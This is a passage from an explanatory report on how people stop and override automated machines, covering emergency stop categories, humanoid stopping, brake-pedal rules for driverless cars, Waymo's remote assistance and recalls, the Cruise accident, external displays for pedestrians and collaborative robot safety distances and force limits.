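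The case for letting automation resist a person's braking is much weaker. Braking can be dangerous in fast traffic, but it reduces the vehicle's kinetic energy, and the person may have seen a hazard that the sensors missed.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Category | What happens | Example with a robot arm |
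|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control cuts power to the motors at once | The arm loses power in mid-movement and its mechanical brakes clamp |
| 1 | The machine uses power to come to a controlled stop, then the control cuts it | The arm slows along its path, halts and loses power |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | The arm holds its position, ready to continue |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, which both end with the power off, because a fault could still move a powered machine. The designer chooses between them by assessing the risks. Category 0 cuts power immediately, but a heavy arm may stop more quickly and predictably in a category 1 stop, where its motors help slow it before the power is cut. Cutting power immediately might also make a gripper drop what it is holding.

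Releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine. Restarting must require a separate command. The original MCAS lacked this protection and could act again five seconds after a pilot let go of the trim switch.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A wheeled warehouse robot normally stays upright without power, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to balance. A category 0 stop, which cuts power, can therefore make it collapse on whoever pressed the button. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall, with its weight evenly spread, toppled over, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second (the square root of 3 × 9.8 × 1.7), or 25 km/h. A real robot would fold at the joints and probably land more slowly, but it could still injure someone.

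With a category 1 stop, the robot could crouch or sit before losing power. That takes time, clear floor and working motors, and a motor fault may be the reason someone pressed the button. Crouching could also crush a hand caught behind the robot's knee. A category 2 stop would keep the robot standing, but the robot might have to step sideways if somebody bumped into it. The standard also does not allow category 2 for emergency stops.

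One possible design uses a single button that makes the robot freeze its arms and lower itself, with a separate circuit that cuts the power if the robot is not down within a fixed time. The robot may still fall when the power is cut, so people need to stay out of its reach. Separate buttons for lowering the robot and cutting its power would let people choose the right response when a hand is trapped, but a frightened person might press the wrong one.

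The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels. In 2025 it was still at an early drafting stage and could change considerably before publication, so manufacturers have to show through their own risk assessment that each kind of stop is safe.

### Cars without a brake pedal

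In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for manual brake controls in vehicles that only an automated system can drive. NHTSA's *Extension of comment period* (2026) later extended the deadline for comments to 26 August. The existing rule, which requires a foot pedal, applies until a final rule takes effect, although manufacturers can seek exemptions, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

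Cars with manual driving controls would keep their pedals, and stopping distances would not change. In cars without those controls, an onboard system would have to operate the brakes, so a manufacturer could not rely only on outside signals. The brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat.

The argument for removing the brake pedal is that a passenger could press it by accident or as a prank and interfere with the driving system (Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). This could leave the car stationary in a fast lane. But the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) asked NHTSA to keep manual brakes for passengers and first responders to use in emergencies and, before removing them, to settle how passengers will stop a car. TTD (2026), a group of transport unions, urged the agency to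 withdraw the proposal.

The proposal does not guarantee passengers any particular stop control. NHTSA wrote that it was "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should direct the car to stop or how the car should respond. It told Jalopnik, in *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes*, that it expects manufacturers to provide some way to stop the car, which would probably vary between them. A passenger might therefore find a button on the ceiling of one robotaxi and have to search through a menu in another.

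AAMVA is right that passenger control should come first. Passengers need some control, though not necessarily a pedal, because they may notice problems such as smoke or a coat caught in the door before the car detects them. Pressing a physical button, in the same place in every vehicle, could make the car pull over at the nearest safe spot, and holding it down could request an immediate stop. The car should confirm the request at once and announce where it will stop, or people will keep pressing the button.

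### Rules for override and stop controls

People must be able to reach the control from wherever they will need it, such as when they are belted into a back seat or pinned against a shelf. The control should not depend on a touchscreen or on the software it is meant to stop.

Each control should have one meaning, and using it should not disable something the person still needs. For example, a switch that stops automatic trimming should leave the pilot's own electric trim working if engineers can separate the two safely. After an override, the machine should indicate which functions are still running. Automation that a person has stopped should stay off until someone deliberately restarts it.

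Teams should test the control under stress, with the alarms, noise and misleading readings that a real fault would produce. The participants should be ordinary users who don't know which fault is coming.

A stop control must leave the machine in a state that is safe for its situation. For an aircraft this means controllable flight in trim, and for a two-legged robot it may mean sitting down. A spacecraft crew may need to keep a system running when they override its software. Designers should consider the worst moments someone might press the control, including after the machine has moved into a dangerous position. They should provide a quick way to undo that movement.

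## How should driverless vehicles work with remote staff, police and people on the street?

A driverless taxi may have nobody on board who can override it. The people who correct its mistakes are either remote staff, who see only what its cameras send, or police officers, road workers and pedestrians, most of whom have no training with it.

### Remote driving and remote assistance

Remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from elsewhere, depends heavily on the connection. Camera images reach the driver late, and commands take time to travel back to the car. The cameras also give a poorer sense of distance than a windscreen does, and the driver cannot feel the car slow or slide.

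Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, and a driver sitting in it brakes at 6 metres per second squared and stops just short of a pedestrian. A remote driver with the same reactions would start braking later, so the car would still be moving when it reached the pedestrian.

| Total delay | Extra distance before braking | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1.4 metres | 15 km/h |
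| 0.3 seconds | 4.2 metres | 25 km/h |
| 0.5 seconds | 6.9 metres | 33 km/h |

A car moving at 10 km/h travels only 1.4 metres during a half-second delay. Remote driving is therefore best kept to slow manoeuvres, such as moving a stranded car to the kerb, and the car's own collision avoidance should stay on.

Remote assistance tolerates delay better than remote driving because the car still does the driving and can wait for an answer. The harder problem is that an assistant may have only seconds to understand a street they have never seen. If a car has stopped behind a lorry, the assistant needs to know whether the lorry is parked or queuing. A live picture may not show this, but a replay of the previous 20 seconds probably would.

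A remote assistant also switches between cars all day. This is less tedious than watching a single car, but the assistant has to work out the situation from scratch for each request, and approval can become routine, as it can for the warehouse supervisor.

### How Waymo's remote staff work

Waymo runs driverless taxis in the United States. According to its *Advice, not control*, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The agents must hold driving licences, and Waymo checks their driving history, tests them for drugs and assesses their colour vision and spatial recognition.

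That is one agent for about 43 vehicles, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 rides an hour for each agent on duty. This ratio works only if most rides need no help.

Remote assistance can fail when many cars need help at the same moment. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo later wrote that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but some had first sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe. The surge of requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A city can learn little about how the service will cope on such a day from the average number of vehicles per staff member.

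Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Waymo told the US Congress it had never used remote driving to perform driving tasks. Some US staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but the company said they had done so only in training. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that the cars can reject suggestions from remote staff.

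This ability to reject bad advice is an important safeguard, but there is some doubt about how well it works. In February 2026, the office of Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, asked seven companies about their remote staff. Every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office concluded that an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim. It also found that delays varied between companies, which suggests that each decides for itself how much delay is safe.

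Some of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Distance adds some delay, but an assistant's knowledge of local roads may matter more. For example, someone who has never driven in California might not recognise a rolling police roadblock.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often the cars need help. Senator Markey's office cites a former Waymo remote operator who said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo reported only 21 disengagements of its driving system in all of 2020. The two figures may refer to different kinds of events, and both are old. Regulators could resolve the question by requiring companies to report how many requests for help their cars send, how long the cars wait for an answer and how often the answer is wrong.

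### Cars that stopped and then set off again

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove in front of a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. US drivers must wait in this situation because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 incidents, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

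Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again before the bus had finished its stop. It also reported that it had designed the software to avoid holding up buses, which is sensible in ordinary traffic but can conflict with the duty to wait.

Waymo updated the software by 17 November 2025, but most of the violations that NHTSA is now examining happened after that. The agency opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

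Waymo had a similar problem with people directing traffic. On 19 November 2026, it filed a recall because its cars might not stay stopped after obeying an officer's hand signal. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November.

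In both cases the car responded correctly at first but then moved too soon. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing van normally assumes that the officer is still there and still wants them to wait. The software also has to keep the instruction in memory while the officer is out of view. A test that checks only whether the car stops would miss this fault.

### Closed freeway lanes

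Waymo filed a second recall on the same day because its cars might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. It had already recalled 3,871 vehicles in June over freeway construction zones. According to The Washington Times (2026), cars in the Phoenix area drove into these zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, and seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane closure cones on 18 May.

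NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. The software could fail to recognise the construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car may detect the cones and still drive past them.

The problem returned in the autumn. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in this kind of "traffic break", a patrol car zigzags slowly across the lanes with its lights on to keep everyone behind it. Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the Waymo car drove briefly onto the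 shoulder before police blocked it.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets. Rivers counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November in the recall documents, and three more on 9 November. Waymo said that none caused a collision or injury. By the end of November, it was still working on a permanent fix.

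Identical software can lead several cars to make the same mistake on the same day, as it did in Phoenix and the Bay Area. When a human driver makes a mistake, the drivers behind can often see that something has gone wrong and respond differently. If someone reviewed the recording of a fleet's first error at once and closed that stretch of road to the other cars, they could avoid repeating it.

Limiting where the cars drive is a crude fix, but it protects road workers while engineers look for a better one. Waymo also limited where its cars drive after finding that they might slow down for a flooded road but not stop. NHTSA noted that the company tightened the weather limits and updated the maps as an interim measure.

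### The incidents beside the crash record

Rivers reports that, by Waymo's own comparison, its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The comparison's value depends on whether the human drivers covered similar roads at similar times. If it is even roughly right, the incidents do not show that the cars are more dangerous than ordinary traffic.

The closed-lane incidents are also rare for the distance driven. In February 2026 the fleet drove more than four million miles a week. At that rate it would have covered about 23 million miles in the 40 days to 9 November, or about two million for each of the 11 incidents. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, since much of that driving was on ordinary streets.

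Crash statistics leave out much of what worries police and road workers. Driving through a work zone without hitting anyone does not count as a crash, and neither does delaying an ambulance. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, alongside a lower rate of serious injuries. Cities therefore need to track separately how often driverless cars block emergency responders or ignore instructions.

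### Sleeping riders

Remote staff also have to look after passengers. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who fell asleep on a six-minute trip. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip ended.

Remote staff can look through the interior cameras and talk to the rider, but they cannot shake the rider awake. If the rider doesn't respond, company rules often require a 911 call, and the emergency crew has to treat it as a serious emergency. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, an average of 11 a month.

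Calling emergency services about an unresponsive rider is reasonable because nobody can reliably tell sleep from a drug overdose on camera. But the company could prevent many of these calls. Shortly before arrival, the car could chime, brighten the cabin lights and ring the rider's phone. The company could also ask riders who book late at night to name someone it may call. If a rider looks unwell or stops breathing normally, staff should skip these steps and call emergency services at once.

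### The Cruise accident

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked but hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the California DMV. She survived with serious injuries.

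The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, published its findings in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to clear the lane after a minor side impact, which is often the right response. The woman's legs were in view of one camera, but the software was no longer tracking her as a pedestrian.

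The analysis concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been a collision and would not have driven on without checking. The car moved off before remote staff could stop it.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind. The accident shows that a minimal risk condition depends on what has just happened. Stopping in a live lane is dangerous, but moving can be worse after a collision with a person. If the software was tracking a pedestrian just before an impact and can no longer locate them, it should act as if they are under the car until someone has checked.

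Cruise made matters worse in its dealings with regulators. The DMV said the company first showed it video only up to the car's initial stop, but Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel found that staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and that they had not mentioned the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits within a month of the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Companies should give investigators the whole recording, including what the car did after the crash.

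### Do external displays help pedestrians?

A pedestrian at a crossing may look for a nod from the driver, but a driverless car has nobody to give one. Designers have proposed lights, symbols or words on the outside of the car to show whether it will give way.

Displays on cars can make pedestrians more confident about crossing. De Clercq and colleagues (2019) showed 28 people approaching cars in virtual reality and asked them to hold down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. Participants felt safe for more of the approach when a car that was giving way had a display. They understood a written message at once but had to learn what the other signals meant.

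This confidence is dangerous when the display is wrong. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah and colleagues (2020) had 60 people make 50 crossings each in a walk-in simulator. The display normally lit up only when the car was giving way. In two trials it lit up but the car did not slow down, and in the first of these, 35% of the participants walked into the road. They had come to rely on the display and paid too little attention to the car's motion, though they may also have been less careful because no real car could hurt them.

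The main objection to displays is that people can already learn most of what they need from how a vehicle moves. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) observed 701 interactions between road users at six sites in three European countries, and found that hand gestures and flashed headlights were rare. Pedestrians questioned afterwards said they had relied mostly on the vehicle's behaviour. A driverless car can show that it is giving way by braking early and stopping well short of the crossing. This also works for people who cannot read a display, though not for blind pedestrians, who need sound.

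A signal can also reach the wrong person. Suppose a car stops for a woman on the left pavement and displays "Walk". A boy on the right pavement reads the same word and steps out in front of a van in the next lane. The car's software may not have detected the boy, and it does not control the van. Colley, Walch and Rukzio (2020) reviewed the research and found that most studies involved one pedestrian and one vehicle. Such studies reveal little about this danger.

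A display should therefore describe only the car's own behaviour, with a word such as "Stopping", and light up only once the car has begun to slow. Even then, people may read it as permission to cross. The evidence doesn't justify requiring displays on every driverless car, and clear braking should take priority. A display might be more useful to a police officer, who has already given an instruction and needs to know whether the car has recognised it.

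### Rules for handing a problem to a remote person

The car should reach a safe state before it requests remote help, or be able to continue safely without a response. A remote assistant should never have to respond within a second or two to prevent a crash.

A car's request to remote staff should include a short replay, a wide view, a map and what the car will do after each possible answer. "Can't tell" should always be one of the answers, and if staff choose it, the car should keep waiting or choose a cautious alternative. Where a wrong answer could kill someone, such as beside a school bus, the software should check the advice against the car's sensor data, and a second person should confirm any advice to proceed.

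Companies should have enough remote staff to handle a city-wide failure, not just an average hour. If the queue for help grows too long, they should stop sending out more cars. They should also test what the cars do when the network fails and no help is available.

### Rules for following human gestures

When someone signals a car to stop, the car should stay stopped until that person releases it or a remote assistant confirms that it may go. Losing sight of the person should not count as a release.

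The car should require less evidence to obey a signal to stop than a signal to go, because a prankster who stops a car delays its passengers, while one who waves it through a red light could kill somebody. The software should look for evidence of authority, such as a uniform, a police car or a worker's stop sign, before it follows a signal that conflicts with the traffic lights. When the evidence is unclear, it should ask a remote assistant. Pranks will still cause delays, and a company can report repeat offenders.

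Engineers should test how the vehicle responds to an officer's gestures when the officer is partly hidden, in rain, at night, and when two people give different signals. They should also test situations without hand signals, such as a patrol car weaving across the lanes.

### Rules for emergency services

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the state's rules on first responders and remote staff. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. When local emergency officials declare a zone closed, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote drivers and assistants. The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital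 Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas also requires emergency response plans, after robotaxis blocked responders there.

Answering within 30 seconds helps only if the person who answers can act, so they should be able to see the car's surroundings, talk to the responder through the car, and immobilise it or move it out of the way. A car ordered to leave a closed zone should pull aside and wait for instructions if its only way out passes through the accident.

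Responders also need a control on the car itself in case the network is down. It should work the same way on every make, and a light on the outside should confirm that the car cannot move by itself. A second step should let a responder steer the car or push it a few metres. Anyone who finds this control could misuse it. In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Requiring a key or code that all emergency services hold for the second step would reduce misuse. Immobilising the car should be quicker, because a bystander may need to do it when someone is trapped.

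Before anyone moves a car after a collision, whether from a distance or by hand, somebody at the scene should look underneath it.

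## How should a robot share space with people?

A factory robot may work within arm's reach of the same person for a whole shift, whereas a driverless car passes most pedestrians in seconds. In 2025 ISO revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for factory robots. Part 1 sets requirements for the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 for the integrator, the company that fits the robot with a tool and installs it in a workplace. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reports that the revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for collaborative robots, which work near people without a fence.

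According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, Part 2 now explicitly covers the parts a robot handles, which the 2011 edition only implied. This matters because a slow, light arm with rounded edges becomes much more dangerous when it carries a sheet of cut metal.

Two main methods protect people near these robots. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops before anyone can touch it. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but not hard enough to injure them.

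### The distance a robot has to keep

A robot needs to keep far enough away that it can stop before a person reaches it. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, set out the specification's formula, which adds up:

- the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops
- the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake
- the robot's braking distance
- margins for how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot

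Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1.0 metre a second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, then travels 0.15 metres in the 0.3 seconds it takes to stop. The margins come to 0.2 metres. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds, and the robot covers 0.10 metres before it brakes. The required distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres.

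When no sensor measures how fast a person is moving, the specification assumes 1.6 metres a second, or 2.0 metres a second at distances below half a metre. Someone who runs at the robot can exceed both speeds.

The next table changes one or two of these illustrative values at a time. The last row assumes the robot brakes at the same rate from half the speed.

| Situation | Reaction time | Margins | Required distance |
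|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 metres | 1.09 metres |
| Slower perception software | 0.3 seconds | 0.2 metres | 1.61 metres |
| Less certain position | 0.1 seconds | 0.4 metres | 1.29 metres |
| Slower and less certain | 0.3 seconds | 0.4 metres | 1.81 metres |
| Robot at 0.5 metres a second | 0.1 seconds | 0.2 metres | 0.69 metres |

Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the distance a robot must keep from a person, because both keep moving. Sensing can therefore matter more than the arm's speed. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a distance of only 0.236 metres for the UR10e, a collaborative arm, moving at 5 metres a second with a reaction time of four milliseconds. That figure excludes the person's reach and any error in measuring their position. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot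 Collaboration* (2022) arrives at about 0.8 metres, with all the margins included, for an arm moving at 0.5 metres a second with a camera system.

The reaction time in the formula must be the longest possible, not the average. To estimate it, Bricher and Müller had the robot's controller flash a light bulb, which their software had to notice before slowing the arm. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because the software then had to process most of another picture first. They measured each version of the software for 300 seconds, which is enough to compare versions but could easily miss a delay that happens once a week.

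The margins can also change from moment to moment. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of humanoid research, describes a method that adjusts a robot arm's safety margin based on the uncertainty in the software's predictions of where a person's hand will go next. The method reduced violations of the safety zone about tenfold.

A safety margin doesn't help if the software fails to recognize a person. In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable plant in South Korea grabbed a man who was checking its sensor and crushed him against a conveyor belt. According to news reports at the time, the robot had failed to distinguish him from the boxes of peppers it was lifting.

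Larry Layne (2023) counted 41 robot-related deaths at US workplaces from 1992 to 2017. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the person, and many of those people were maintaining a robot. Maintainers often have to work inside the protected distance, so they need a power lockout that does not depend on the robot's sensors. Fixed robots accounted for 83% of the deaths, so the count is of little use for assessing walking robots.

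### How hard a robot may touch someone

A robot can't practically stay a metre away from a person when they are assembling the same part. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts the robot's speed, so that the force and pressure of a collision stay below the limits for the part of the body it hits. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains that the permitted speed depends on the robot's mass and shape, and on tables of these limits.

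*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how to turn a force limit into a speed limit. The calculation treats the body as a spring. Pressing a spring of stiffness *k* to the maximum force *F* stores energy of *F*²/2*k*, so the collision must not transfer more than that. The maximum speed is then

*v* = *F* / √(*k* × *m*)

Here *m* combines the moving mass of the robot and the mass of the body part, using 1/*m* = 1/*m*(robot) + 1/*m*(body).

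In an illustrative case, with values not taken from the standard, a robot with 10 kilograms of moving mass hits a body region that has a mass of 40 kilograms, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 150 newtons. The effective combined mass is 8 kilograms, and the maximum speed is 0.34 metres a second. If the body region were three times as stiff, the maximum speed would fall to 0.19 metres a second. Doubling the robot's moving mass instead would lower it to 0.26 metres a second.

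Designers need to limit pressure separately from force, because a screwdriver tip concentrates force on a tiny area. An arm that is safe with an empty gripper can be unsafe with a tool, and a blade may be dangerous at any useful speed. Designers also need to look for places where the robot could trap a hand against a table, because a trapped hand cannot move with the blow.

### Movement that shows the goal early

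A robot can respect both limits and still worry people. In *A vision-based closed-loop framework for adaptive ergonomic human-robot collaboration*, some participants remained concerned when a robot with collision avoidance came close or moved unexpectedly. Comfortable distances also vary with movement, context and culture, according to *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*.

One remedy is to make the robot's goal obvious from the way it moves. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early, from predictable motion, which is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Engineers had tended to treat the two as one property.

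Suppose a robot is reaching for a green bottle that stands to the right of a red one. The direct path is predictable, but at first a person watching can't tell which bottle the robot is reaching for. If the robot swings its hand out to the right, the path is longer, but the person can rule out the red bottle almost at once.

The model assumes that people expect a robot to be efficient. For each possible goal, it works out the detour, meaning how much longer the whole route would be than the best one, given the movement so far. The goal's probability falls as the detour grows:

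P(goal, given the movement so far) ∝ P(goal) × e^(−detour)

Suppose both bottles are equally likely at first, and 10 centimetres of extra path count as one unit of detour. On a nearly direct path, the movement so far might imply a detour of 2 centimetres for the green bottle and 6 for the red one. The odds on green are then e^0.4 (about 1.5 to 1), a probability of 60%. With a wider swing, the detours might be 5 and 25 centimetres, which gives odds of e^2 and a probability of 88%. The planning software looks for a path that makes the right goal likely as early as possible.

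In an experiment that Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) report in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, participants watched a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human move towards one of two goals. They stopped the movement when they thought they knew the goal, and an early correct answer scored more than a late one. Participants scored 6.75 on average for legible movements and 5.73 for predictable ones, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

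The effect was weaker for the human than for the dot or HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even slight oddness lowers their confidence. If that also applies to robots that look human, those robots will have less room to exaggerate their movements.

Exaggerating a robot's movement helps only up to a point. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, the researchers tested seven degrees of exaggeration. Scores rose at first and then levelled off. The researchers then showed 90 people the first half of a movement and asked where the robot was heading. People who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object.

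Legible motion also seems to help when people do a physical task with a robot. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) found that legible motion led to more fluent teamwork than predictable motion, and that motion planned without regard to the observer could harm coordination. In a task with the robot HERB, cited in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, legible motion cut the time people needed to infer the robot's goal by 33% but did not make them feel safer. Earlier studies cited in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) did link legible motion to perceived safety, comfort and trust, so the evidence on how people feel about it is mixed.

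Designers should use legible motion when a robot has two or more plausible goals and a person's response depends on which one it is pursuing. They should calculate the separation distance for the exaggerated path that legible motion follows, because a wide swing can bring the arm closer to someone standing on that side.

### Lights, arrows and headsets

A robot can also signal its next move. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot that was about to turn, pass someone, start moving or deal with a pedestrian at a crossing. Participants predicted what the robot would do next by choosing from six answers.

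| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

Without a signal, people did no better than chance. Adding a second signal with the same meaning did not improve on speech or text alone. When two signals contradicted each other, people were no less confident than with no signal, which is a reason to prevent contradictions in the design rather than rely on people to notice them.

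These figures probably overstate how well text works, because the robot's display was enlarged and visible in every video. A real passer-by may be behind the robot or unable to read the language. Speech is similarly hard to hear in a noisy factory.

Light signals work poorly until people have learned what they mean. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes a test in a corridor 1.85 metres wide, where a robot used an LED turn signal as a person walked towards it. The robot turned too late for anyone to avoid it by watching its movement alone. Participants did not understand the signal, so it did not help them. *Unclogging Our Arteries* (2019) reports that people understood the signal after seeing the robot use it and turn once. But a robot in a public building would have to recognise each newcomer and find a chance to demonstrate the signal.

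Signals from factory robots can be just as unclear. In *It's your turn!* (2021), a virtual robot arm finished its part of a task and signalled that the person should take over. Only 20% to 40% of participants understood the signal on the first attempt. Some of the others rearranged the objects, gestured to the robot or tried to move its arm. Trying to move a real robot's arm could be dangerous. A gesture combined with a light stood out compared with either one alone.

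A projector can show people where not to stand by drawing the robot's path on the floor. *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021) cites an experiment in which a projected path encouraged people to choose a safer route. Hetherington and colleagues (2021) found projected arrows more socially acceptable than flashing lights, according to *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025). That paper also criticizes studies of such signals for usually assuming that the person is giving the robot their full attention. Someone carrying a box, for example, may not see the floor.

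Augmented reality headsets can show wearers a robot's path, but they don't necessarily make people more aware of their surroundings. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) had 30 people search a cluttered room with a four-legged robot. Half wore a headset that showed the robot's position through obstacles and the next 4.5 metres of its path. The others had the same information on a phone map. The researchers paused the task three times to ask participants about the robot and the room.

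At the first pause, 13 of the 15 headset users knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 phone users. But headset users were no better at anticipating the robot's movements, or at noticing hazards such as a remote-controlled car crossing their path. Eye tracking suggested this was because they looked less at the map but spent much of the time they saved looking at the graphics instead of the room. A headset may be more useful to someone who stands still and checks a robot arm's planned path before it moves.

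### Spoken commands and untrained users

An integrator can calculate distances and forces for a fixed job because the path, the tool and the load are known. A robot that takes open-ended spoken commands has no fixed job. If someone says "bring me the pan", the pan may be empty or full of hot oil, and a child may be standing between the stove and the table. A robot whose software learned movements from examples may also take a different path each time. *Embodied AI* (2025) argues that changing surroundings make it hard to prove safety with repeatable, exhaustive tests, and that developers increasingly rely on statistical evidence.

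A simpler system, separate from the software that interprets the command, should therefore enforce the limits on speed, force and distance, whatever task the software chooses. The robot should also name the object and the destination before it starts a task with a hot, sharp or heavy load, so that the person can correct a misunderstanding.

ISO 10218 is a two-part safety standard for industrial robots and was not written for homes. ANSI, the US standards institute, notes that Part 1 does not apply to non-industrial robots, although its principles can be useful for them. According to ISO (2025), Part 2 does not cover situations where the public or non-working adults have access. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots. Force limits for adult workers may be too high for a toddler, whose head can be level with a robot's hands.

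Untrained people also differ in what they expect. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five novices how HERB would reach for a bottle, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time. A manufacturer cannot assume that a movement its engineers find natural will seem natural to a customer.

### What a humanoid changes

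A two-legged robot has to keep its balance while it stops, which also affects the separation distance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a work cell that Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) built at Siemens, where a Unitree G1 humanoid carried a one-inch cube between two stations. A light curtain, which detects anyone who breaks its beams, guarded the open side. The stop itself took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds because a robot in mid-step has to put its foot down first.

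Including delays in sensing and communication, the worst-case time was about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.76 metres in that time, not counting any margin or movement by the robot. The cell measured only 3 by 1.5 metres, and few kitchens have 1.76 metres of clear floor around the person using them.

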